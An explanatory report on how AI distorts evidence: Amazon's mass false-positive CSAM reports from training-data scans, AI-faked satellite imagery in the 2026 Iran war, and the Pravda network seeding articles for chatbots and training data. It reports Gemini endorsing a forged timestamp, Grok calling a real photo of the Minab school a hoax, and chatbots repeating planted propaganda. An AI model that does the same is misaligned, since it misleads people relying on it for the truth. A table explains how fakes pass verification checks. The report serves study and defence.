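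Amazon deliberately used "an over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, a spokesperson told Bloomberg in an investigation reprinted as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. That makes sense for cleaning training data, because wrongly discarding a million harmless items out of billions barely affects the model, but it makes much less sense for reporting. Amazon could have discarded every match but reported only the closest ones, or had people check matches before reporting them. Its photo-storage service, Amazon Photos, already had people verify matches, and it reported 21,437 images in 2025.

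Amazon reported all 1,098,047 detections from the training-data scan to NCMEC. Company staff later reviewed them and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.60%, as false positives. The scanner's precision was therefore 0.4%, although its false-positive rate was low. If "billions" means at least two billion items, it wrongly flagged at most about one harmless item in 1,800. Precision was low because real matches were even rarer than false positives, another example of the base-rate problem.

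It is unclear how much staff time the reports took. They arrived without the file, its hash or a web address, so NCMEC could do little except set them aside. NCMEC normally asks the site hosting an abusive image to remove it, and in 2025 removal took 2.6 days on average. It couldn't make these requests for the 4,376 real images Amazon found until the company supplied the web addresses it had, after its review.

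### One checkbox, several meanings

The CyberTipline's reporting form has a box labelled "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, and colleagues learned from interviews that companies ticked it for different reasons. A ticked box could mean that someone had generated new imagery, typed a prompt asking for it or uploaded a known image to an AI tool. It could also mean that a company had found known material in its training data. The form had space to explain, but companies often left it blank in automated reports.

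Amazon filed its scan results through an account called Amazon AI Services. The account averaged 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The story, reprinted in The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), attributed 380,000 of them to Amazon. A correction the next day explained that the total also included attempts to create such material, but not what Amazon had been doing. In September, NCMEC published a lower figure for the same six months, 440,419, without a breakdown, and called the rise alarming. A press release for a Senate bill on AI training data cited the newspaper story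 as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

Bloomberg published Amazon's explanation on 29 January 2026. None of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78% of the 485,000 reports did not. Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day, asking for a clearer form and a public correction. The letter described all 380,000 reports as matches to known CSAM, but Amazon's review later showed that this was also wrong. In an update the next day, Pfefferkorn noted that many were probably not CSAM. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

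The old number outlived the correction. On 2 March, Grassley cited the 440,419 reports while warning that AI cases were "skyrocketing", in a letter that also cited Bloomberg's investigation. NCMEC separated Amazon's reports from the rest when it replied on 16 March, and the same breakdown appeared at the end of the month in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Reports linked to generative AI had risen from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The last figure breaks down roughly as follows:

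| Subject of AI-linked reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services' scans, with nothing investigators could use | 1.1 million |
| Material that other reports identified as coming from AI training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI tools to an existing file without a prompt | 145,000 |
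| Other uses, such as chat | 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000 |

The categories fall about 70,000 short of the total. The 2024 figure of 67,000 may need a similar correction, because Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the box on all of them, they made up nearly half of that figure.

### The growth that did happen

Some of the corrections understated the number of reports about AI-generated CSAM. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that these reports were "very low-volume", and Techdirt agreed. Both relied on Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline and had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Two months later, NCMEC's breakdown included more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate such material. McNulty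 may have meant only reports about training data, which was the subject of the Bloomberg story. Even the 182,000 figure is a poor measure of how many images people made, because most of those reports concerned the use of AI tools on existing files.

Counts by people who examine the files are better evidence. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit whose analysts assess suspected material, confirmed 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 AI-generated still images out of 449,298 in 2025, or about 1%. IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the half-year figure as 6,310.

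These counts depend on where analysts look and whether they can still recognize synthetic images, and they are probably too low. But they show fast growth from a small base, which is a different problem from the one the 485,000 figure seemed to indicate.

Companies also failed to label much of the AI-generated material they reported. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labelled just over 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The companies' labels therefore understated the problem when measured by files, although they exaggerated it when measured by reports.

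### What Amazon and NCMEC changed

Grassley opened an inquiry into Amazon and seven other companies in April 2026. Amazon (2026) replied that it had retracted the false reports and added filters to its scanner. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), by August Amazon also had people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, and it included each file, the file's name and its source address in the reports.

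Amazon had told Bloomberg in January that it didn't have the data needed for a report police could act on. The data was missing at least partly by design. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company built its systems not to collect or retain information about the underlying content, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

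The committee credits its inquiry with the improvements at all eight companies. But NCMEC had already noticed better reports from Amazon in the early months of 2026, so Bloomberg's story and NCMEC's complaints probably helped. Some companies had responded to NCMEC earlier. More than 90% of the reports from Elon Musk's AI company xAI were initially useless to police because they contained so little information about the user. After NCMEC took the matter to X Corp., which runs the social network X, xAI resubmitted all of them with fuller details. It then filed another 127,000 reports in the first months of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

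NCMEC has been slower to fix the form. It told Pfefferkorn in January that it was early in a multi-year overhaul that would allow more detailed reporting, and that no form can help if companies choose not to fill it in. In June, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC how many of the AI-linked reports it had passed to police in Georgia were actionable. If journalists had asked the same about the national total in July 2025, they would have learned that none of Amazon's reports were actionable.

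Public criticism could also lead companies to scan less, since scanning is voluntary and a company can avoid embarrassment over false reports by doing less of it. Amazon says it will keep scanning, and the other large AI companies that spoke to Bloomberg said they also check their training data.

### The dispute over Meta's tips

Amazon's reports were easy to set aside because they were all alike. Police have had more trouble with reports from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than half of the CyberTipline's total, and officers testifying in New Mexico in February 2026 complained of "junk" tips from its automated moderation.

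NCMEC made similar complaints to Grassley in March. It found problems with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about enticement and trafficking, many of which police could not pursue. Some came from software that misclassified adult users as children. Others duplicated earlier reports or contained violent material unrelated to child exploitation. Investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they lacked the information to open a case, according to The Washington Times (2026).

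Meta (2026) answered NCMEC's criticisms in a letter to Grassley in May. It acknowledged a temporary influx of duplicates in mid-2025, after it expanded scanning on Instagram, and a fault that bundled unrelated violent files into reports, and said it had fixed both. Meta defended its age-guessing software but accepted that its reports hadn't explained why it thought a self-declared adult was a child. Without that explanation, police couldn't persuade a judge to approve a request for records. Meta now includes at least 30 messages of conversation in text-based reports and marks cases where the software's guess contradicts the user's stated age.

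Meta also blamed NCMEC for part of the flood. In September 2025 the two organisations had agreed on a new category for sexualised conversations without aggravating factors, which NCMEC would treat as informational. A coding error at NCMEC sent these reports straight to the task forces instead. Meta says it discovered the error in January 2026, and that fixing it cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%. Meta has an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but if its account is right, it had already marked as low priority some of the tips that officers were complaining about in February.

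Meta plans to cut the number of low-priority reports further, which risks losing some important ones. Meta says NCMEC had specifically asked it to limit reports about suicide to the most urgent cases. In March, NCMEC criticised Meta for failing to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts on 11 occasions.

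## Fake satellite images in the 2026 Iran war

The 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February with US and Israeli strikes on Iran, and Iran fired back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. In the first two weeks, The New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos about the fighting, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Unlike NCMEC, which knew which company had filed each report, the journalists and researchers who followed the war often didn't know who had made the pictures they saw.

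Some of these fakes were satellite images, which OSINT analysts had long used to check other evidence. Brumfiel (2026), in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, quotes Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat, who considered satellite images fairly reliable because they were hard to fake. Satellites are expensive, but anyone can download and edit the pictures they take. In *Fact check* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, the OSINT analyst Brady Africk points out that people wrongly assume an image that is difficult to capture must also be difficult to fake.

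### How analysts verify an event

On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 170 people, most of them children. Journalists first had to geolocate videos of the aftermath, or work out where they were filmed. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports that EBU members found the school on satellite images near two Revolutionary Guard buildings, which they recognised by signs in Farsi. Eyewitness videos confirmed the area.

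Analysts also use shadows to check roughly what time an image was taken. The height of a wall divided by the length of its shadow gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so if a 10-metre wall casts a 10-metre shadow, the sun is at 45 degrees. At a known place and date, the sun is at that angle at most twice a day, and the direction of the shadow shows whether it was morning or afternoon. Weather records and shop signs can help establish the date.

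Analysts then use earlier imagery to narrow down when the damage occurred. If a roof is whole in Monday's satellite picture and has a hole in Wednesday's, something hit it in between. Finally, they look for independent sources. Ten accounts that repost one video count as one source. For Minab, Bellingcat compared a video of the strike with separate footage of a Tomahawk missile flying over Tehran.

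The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that several newsrooms concluded an American Tomahawk had probably hit the school. President Trump denied US involvement, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that "open source is not the place" to settle such questions. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had also found the United States responsible.

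### What a generated image can imitate

A fake can now pass parts of every one of these checks.

| Check | What it can establish | How a fake can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The picture matches a real place | The forger edits a real picture of that place |
| Time | Shadows, weather and landmarks fit the stated date | The forger adds a false timestamp and leaves the shadows alone |
| Earlier imagery | What changed, and between which dates | The forger supplies a genuine "before" picture |
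| Independent sources | Other people recorded the same event | The forger depicts a real attack, or posts from several accounts |

Generating a real place from scratch is harder than editing an existing image of it. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, staff of the human-rights group WITNESS judged that the video models of late 2025 still got the details of real locations wrong, though they expected this limitation to disappear soon. Editing a satellite image avoids the problem because the roads and rooftops are already correct.

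Footage of a confirmed attack can still be fake. WITNESS cites a video that Israel released of its strike on Tehran's Evin prison. The strike was real, and major newsrooms accepted the video, but WITNESS considers it a convincing fabrication.

AI assistants can make these checks worse. Staff at WITNESS took a photograph of a burnt-out shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, and used an image generator to make it look undamaged. They added a timestamp of 10:45 on 15 October 2025, three months after the fire. Google's Gemini cited the shadows and street activity as support for that time. It mentioned the fire only when the staff asked directly whether the building still looked like that.

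Old footage with a new caption is still common, but a reverse image search often finds the original. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’ includes fake and old footage* (2026) traced some clips in one compilation to Lebanon and Gaza. A newly generated scene has no earlier copy unless the forger based it on a public picture.

### The naval base in Bahrain

The best-known satellite fake of the war was made from such a picture. In March, the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted two images on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's fact-checkers found that the site was a US naval base in Manama, the capital of Bahrain. The "before" image matched a Google Earth capture dated 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles.

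An AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn describes a row of cars parked in identical positions in the authentic image and the altered "after" image, although the two should have been taken more than a year apart. If a car park has 20 bays, each occupied half the time and independently of the others, the chance that two unrelated days show the same pattern of full and empty bays is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Real car parks are less random, but the match was still strong evidence that someone had made the "after" image from the authentic one.

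The buildings had also changed shape between the two images, and the debris formed repeating patterns. The newspaper's post drew more than 950,000 views, and copies in several languages brought the total into the millions.

Iran did attack the Bahrain base. Satellite images from Planet Labs and Airbus, which The New York Times published, showed real damage there, but it was different from the damage in the fake image. Someone who checked only whether Iran had hit the base would have accepted the fake and got the extent of the damage wrong. Strick (2026) notes in *OSINT Field Notes #13* that the real damage did not make the fabricated image authentic.

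The forger could have avoided the most obvious clue by erasing a few cars. Strick gives another example of a careless edit, in which repeated squares of copied forest covered a Russian military site on Yandex's maps. Images from other providers showed the buildings. A more varied edit made with generative AI might have looked convincing by itself, but comparing it with those images would still have exposed it.

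### Nonsense coordinates and copied smoke

Another fake image supposedly showed American and Israeli jets had bombed a decoy in Iran, the painted outline of an aircraft, while the real planes were safe elsewhere. The analyst Tal Hagin flagged it, and AFP reported that the coordinates printed on it were gibberish, so no one could use them to look up the place. AFP also found that the image contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to the images they make.

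Forgers can easily avoid both clues by typing in real coordinates, which takes a few seconds, and using another company's tool. Detection software is an uncertain substitute. ImageWhisperer, a detection tool, rated one picture of burning oil fields in Qatar only 73% likely to be AI-generated, even though the picture had Gemini's visible watermark in the corner. DW advises caution with such tools because they sometimes flag real photographs as AI-generated.

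Experienced investigators can dismiss the crudest fakes quickly. Sam Dubberley, who leads digital investigations at Human Rights Watch, says in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that the fakes have slowed the work without changing its methods. Investigators who preserve evidence for possible trials must now also show that an image isn't synthetic. WITNESS received an unprecedented number of requests for forensic checks in the first weeks of the war. The New York Times counted about eight new fakes a day, far fewer than the alerts in a company's security queue. But a careful check can take an expert hours, and investigators must also examine real pictures that people have called fake.

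### Impostor analysts and fantasy footage

Some forgers also impersonated the analysts. In January 2026, someone opened an X account in the name of MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite imagery. The account used the company's logo and gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland". It posted a black-and-white picture of smoke rising from the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar. The oil tanks matched Google Earth images of the site, but the smoke plumes were all at nearly the same stage of development, which suggested that someone had copied one plume several times.

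The real MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and in February it warned that every X account in its name was an impostor. The fake account eventually disappeared. An impostor like this makes a picture seem to come from a credible, independent source, so people may not check the picture itself. Some social networks now disclose where an account's operators are. Strick used this information to show that people in Sri Lanka were running pages that posed as British and Australian "patriots".

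According to the analytics firm Cyabra, most of the war's AI fakes served pro-Iranian propaganda. But some people who make such images may just want an audience. During the twelve-day war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, the *Tehran Times* posted a video of Tel Aviv in ruins, captioned "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". EDMO's *The First AI War*, an analysis by the Iranian fact-checkers Factnameh, traced it to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly makes AI videos of imaginary destruction. A crater that people shared as proof of an Iranian strike came from an art account and predated the war.

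X and TikTok pay some creators according to how much attention their posts get, so these creators can earn money from a spectacular fake whichever side it favours. It is unclear how much anyone earned from either war.

### When the real pictures disappeared

Analysts could expose the Bahrain fake using an old image still on Google Earth. But they needed new images to find out what had really happened to the base, and American companies were restricting access to them.

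Planet Labs, which runs a large fleet of imaging satellites, first delayed its pictures of the region by four days. On 10 March it extended the delay to two weeks, Arana (2026) reported in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*. Its main American competitor, Vantor, was also restricting images. Both companies said at the time that they weren't acting on government orders. But on 4 April, Planet told customers that it would withhold the images indefinitely because the US government had asked it to, according to Shakil (2026) of Reuters. The government had made the same request of all satellite image providers.

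Officials reasonably feared that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets. But the images had also shown more damage to American bases than the administration had publicly acknowledged, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the restrictions worked, because Chinese companies and others soon offered pictures of the same places. The restrictions may therefore have hurt journalists and aid organisations more than Iran.

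With a two-week delay, a fake posted on the day of an attack could circulate for two weeks before outside analysts saw a Planet image from that day. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, told Storybench, in an article GIJN reprinted, that the delay mainly made the group less certain early on. DW argues that fakes filled the gap left by missing images. The timing only partly supports this, because The New York Times had counted its 110 fakes by about mid-March, weeks before Planet's indefinite block. The restrictions probably did more to keep fakes circulating than to prompt people to make them.

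When explosions hit Tehran on 13 June 2025, Factnameh's staff expected the usual old pictures with false captions but found none, because residents had posted so much real footage. AI-generated scenes of destruction in Israel still appeared within about a day, so the abundance of real footage from Tehran did not prevent fakes about Israel.

*The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how, during the block, Washington Post reporters collected 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and worked out the location of each. They checked 109 against pictures from the European public satellite programme Sentinel-2. In May they reported that Iran had damaged 15 American military sites, and they counted at least 228 damaged structures or items of equipment. Each Sentinel-2 pixel covers about ten metres, which is too coarse to show a parked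 car but often good enough to show that a large building has burned. The reporters had reason to distrust the Iranian images, but could still use them as leads because Sentinel-2 had independently photographed the same places.

Planet reopened its archive in early July after nearly four months, according to SatNews (2026). In November, Militarnyi described access as only partly restored. By then, the limits had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where researchers use satellite images to assess what civilians need.

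### Real pictures dismissed as fake

In June 2025, Factnameh spent part of its time defending real images. Some people insisted that a photograph from Tehran of a body in the rubble came from Syria. Many also dismissed a video of an Israeli strike on a busy Tehran street as AI-generated propaganda, but Factnameh called it authentic. WITNESS describes what is probably the same footage, from the Tajrish district, as unresolved. Online fact-checkers and forensics experts judged it genuine, some after matching the buildings to a real street. But the AI-detection experts WITNESS consulted noticed blurring and odd movement that might indicate editing, though no one disputes that the strike killed civilians.

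After the Minab attack, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Investigators then confirmed it was genuine, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026), by Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that people rejected images from Minab because the lighting looked too good or the scene looked like a performance.

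Garbled writing helped expose the painted-aircraft fake, but it has also misled people. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a young man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Strangers accused him of being AI-generated because the English words embroidered on his blanket made no sense, but manufacturers often print misspelled English on cheap textiles as decoration. Viewers who reject every odd-looking picture will catch more fakes but also discard more real evidence.

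Doubt can also make warnings less useful. Alimardani and Rigot write that many Iranians in June 2025 didn't trust Israeli notices to leave parts of Tehran. Some notices were vague or arrived in the middle of the night, and AI-generated emergency alerts circulated at the same time. After decades of official lies, some Iranians also assumed that their government was inventing the casualties. AI worsened a distrust that Iranians already had good reasons for.

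### What watermarks and signatures can prove

On 30 July 2026, Google added a button to Google Earth that let users generate an altered satellite image of any place from a typed description. Brumfiel's colleagues at NPR used it to make images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded. The tool refused none of the requests made by the researcher Henk van Ess, which included a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. Google withdrew the feature the next day. It said that other Google Earth users could not see the generated images and that all carried a watermark, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026).

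Van Ess objected that the fakes were "made inside the thing people use to check whether pictures are true". Forgers could already download a Google Earth picture and alter it elsewhere, as the Bahrain image shows, so withdrawing the button made faking only slightly less convenient.

Google says anyone can check an image for its SynthID watermark by asking the Gemini app or using its Lens search tool (The National, 2026). If the check finds the watermark, Google's AI almost certainly made or altered at least part of the image. The result doesn't identify which part, and Google says the watermark also covers content that AI has only enhanced, so a real photograph sharpened with a Google tool could carry it.

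Failing to find a SynthID mark is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose half of the images an analyst receives are fake, 40% of the fakes carry a detectable mark and no real image does. Out of 100 images, 80 have no mark, and 30 of those are fake. An unmarked image therefore has a 37.5% chance of being fake, not much below the 50% chance before the check. Fakes can lack the mark because tools from companies other than Google don't necessarily add it, and because some forgers still paste in smoke and craters by hand.

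Signed provenance takes the opposite approach of identifying authentic files. Under C2PA, the main technical standard, a camera or program attaches a record of where a file came from and how it has changed. It uses a secret key to sign this record along with a hash, the kind of short code that Amazon's scanner compared. Anyone can then verify who signed the file and whether it has changed since. If a satellite company signed its pictures, an impostor who copied its logo still couldn't forge its signature.

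An image can have a valid signature and still be false. Strick recalls that in 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists bought an aerial photograph of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands and found that someone had replaced a weapons storage area with trees, fields and invented roads. If the seller had signed that file, the signature would have been valid. A signature also doesn't stop someone from posting a genuine picture of Bahrain and calling it Qatar.

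Newsrooms also received suspect images from trusted suppliers during the war. *Der Spiegel* removed several pictures of Iran that were very likely AI-generated, The Decoder reports. They had come from an agency called SalamPix through the French agency Abaca Press. All the companies involved were real, but none had caught them. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a Revolutionary Guard platform without labelling them.

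At present, a missing signature is almost no evidence that an image is fake. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that most phones don't sign pictures and most platforms don't display provenance. If half the images are fake and only 1% of the authentic ones have signatures, an unsigned image is still about 50% likely to be fake. If 90% of authentic images had signatures, an unsigned image would be 91% likely to be fake. Missing provenance would then be useful evidence, but it would make authentic images from witnesses with old phones equally suspect.

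### False ship positions

A false ship position can go straight into software without first having to convince a person, as a fake image usually does. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) was designed to prevent collisions between ships. A ship's transponder takes its position from GPS and broadcasts it by radio to nearby vessels. Volunteers on the coast also receive the messages and upload them to tracking websites such as MarineTraffic. The messages are not encrypted, and the websites do not verify what volunteers submit, according to researchers at Cardiff University writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

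On 19 June 2021, MarineTraffic showed two NATO warships leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within a few miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams in Odesa showed that both ships had stayed in port. Newspapers speculated about a GPS attack or a hidden transmitter. The Cardiff researchers suggest a simpler explanation. Anyone can submit position data to the site, so the forger may never have broadcast a radio signal.

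Banks, insurers and port authorities use software that scores ships for signs of smuggling or sanctions evasion, and AIS tracks are among its main inputs. A false visit to an embargoed port could raise an innocent ship's score, and a false track somewhere else could conceal a real visit. Simple plausibility checks would catch a track that crossed the Black Sea in one minute, but a slower forgery could pass. Odesa is roughly 300 kilometres from Sevastopol, so a forged track that covers the distance in ten hours implies a speed of 30 kilometres an hour, which is normal for a warship.

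Webcams exposed the false 2021 tracks because the ships were in a busy port. For a tanker in the open sea, the best check may be a satellite image, which was harder to get in the Gulf for much of 2026. AIS positions can also be wrong without anyone forging them. A transponder broadcasts the position its GPS receiver calculates, so interference aimed at drones or missiles could also make passing ships appear in the wrong place on the map.

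### Few documented effects on official decisions

Published accounts of the war contain little evidence that a fake satellite image changed a military or government decision. In 2025, Iranian officials claimed for weeks that their forces had shot down Israeli F-35 jets, and AI-generated pictures of wreckage circulated with the claim. State television retracted it on 10 July. But the officials had strong reasons to make the claim even without the pictures, so the pictures may not have changed what they believed.

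Errors by automated systems are better documented. After the Minab strike, users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about a real photograph of the destroyed school. Grok answered that the picture was old, and some users claimed the photograph showed a 2021 attack in Kabul. According to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, whose findings the EBU published, Grok repeated the mistake for hours and called the news reports a hoax. It also accepted messages from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence.

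The most powerful governments may be harder to fool because they have their own satellites. Smaller states, aid organisations and newsrooms depend more on public or commercial images, and their mistakes are more likely to become known. Intelligence agencies rarely publish their mistakes, so the small number of documented cases is only weak evidence that fakes haven't misled them.

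## False articles published for search engines and AI models to collect

The forgers in the Iran war had to fool people who examined pictures one at a time. OSINT teams also follow written news, often with software that collects far more articles than anyone could read. Propagandists can publish false articles for that software to collect. The same articles can reach the public through chatbots, which often search the web before answering questions about the news.

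### From articles to events

An automated OSINT pipeline turns articles into a ranked list of events. A team watching for attacks on ports might build one like this:

1. A crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages, collects articles from news sites, blogs and public social media channels.
2. A filter removes duplicates, so that a story reprinted word for word counts once.
3. An extraction program records what each remaining article describes, such as an explosion at a named port on a given date, and groups the records that match.
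4. The pipeline counts the sources for each event. An explosion with five sources might raise an alert, while one with a single source stays on a list that few people read.
5. A language model summarises the top events for an analyst.

Counting sources is a sensible way to rank events if the sources are independent. The duplicate filter does little to ensure that they are, because it compares texts, not authors. One common method cuts each article into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measures how many runs two articles share. If someone replaces every fifth word, every run contains a replaced word, and the articles no longer match at all. A language model can rewrite an article this way, or translate it, in seconds. Software that compares meanings could catch such copies, but it would also merge the reports of two journalists who separately saw the same explosion, which the pipeline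 needs to count as two sources.

### Five reports from one author

Suppose each of five reports has a 20% chance of being wrong. If five people gathered them independently, the probability that all five are wrong is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If one author wrote all five, the reports are right or wrong together, and the probability is 20%.

The error also distorts the estimate of whether the event happened. Suppose that before any reports, the odds of an explosion at the port today are 1 to 100, and that a source is four times as likely to report an explosion if one happened as if none did. Each independent report multiplies the odds by four, so five of them bring the odds to 1,024 to 100, a probability of about 91%. Five articles by one author should count as one report, which gives odds of 4 to 100, or about 4%. If the author invented the story, even 4% is too high, because they would have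 published it whether or not anything had exploded.

Propagandists hide the common origin of articles they place on different sites, whereas newspapers usually credit the agency whose reports they print. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human-rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Russia's Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. In tests by the British think tank Demos, AI models cited the foundation's material through 437 links, on sites that reinforced one another. Demos calls the technique "synthetic laundering".

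Real news outlets sometimes help hide where a false story came from. A Russian operation known as Storm-1516 often starts with an AI-generated video of a fake witness, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation*. Minor blogs and Telegram channels repeat the story in several languages until a careless Western outlet picks it up without mentioning its origin. Checking who owns each website no longer helps then, because some of the owners are independent.

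### The Pravda network

The best-known publisher of articles meant for search engines and AI models is Pravda, a Moscow-based network. It has about 150 websites, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The operators write little themselves. They copy material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials, and translate it automatically.

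Few people seem to read these sites, which are repetitive and nearly identical. *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, a student project at the University of Michigan, explains that this led analysts to suspect the articles were meant for AI models. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, named the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for "large language model").

A chatbot can retrieve a false article through a web search and use it in an answer. The article can also enter the training data of a later model. Retrieval can happen as soon as a search engine lists the page, and the chatbot's operator can stop it by blocking the site. Training takes months or years to have an effect, and that effect is harder to find or undo.

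The evidence that Pravda's operators intended either effect is mostly indirect. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". So the idea was circulating in Moscow, but the quotation doesn't show that Pravda's operators had adopted it. The network's sites also give crawlers a full directory of their pages, which makes them easy to copy in bulk, but ordinary publishers do the same to get search traffic.

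DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors regularly used Pravda sites as sources. DFRLab, the digital forensics lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warns that such links may get around restrictions on sanctioned outlets such as RT, whose material Pravda copies. A filter that blocks both RT and Pravda would still let through a Wikipedia article that cites Pravda.

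### NewsGuard's audits

Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Their March 2025 audit tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda had spread, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, as The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports. Some summaries misreported these results, including *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025) from PISM, a Polish research institute, which said that a third of the chatbots, rather than a third of the answers, repeated the claims.

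In August 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on a wider range of false news claims. They repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. This means that 26% of the answers they gave in 2024 were wrong (18 of every 69). If the questions they refused were no harder than the rest, answering every question explains about half of the increase. Web access may explain some of the rest. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that it made chatbots more accurate on some questions but exposed them to more falsehoods on others.

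One claim in the August audit was a fabricated story from the Pravda network about the speaker of Moldova's parliament. Six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot had stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March but now cited the network's posts on the Russian social media site VK.

### A flood or a gap in coverage

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They argue that chatbots cite Pravda's sites because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic has to use whatever it finds.

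On 22 April 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok the same 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of the answers that cited Pravda used the link to support the claim. Most of the others treated the claim as unverified or disputed, though about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports.

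The researchers' argument rested mainly on which types of question produced the 34 citations. Three questions about well-known false claims that major news organisations had debunked produced none. Five questions from NewsGuard's audit produced 14, and five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia, produced 20. The researchers reasoned that if flooding had worked, Pravda should have turned up in answers to every type of question.

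This is suggestive but based on little data. The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, so they provide less independent evidence than answers to 416 different questions would. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot.

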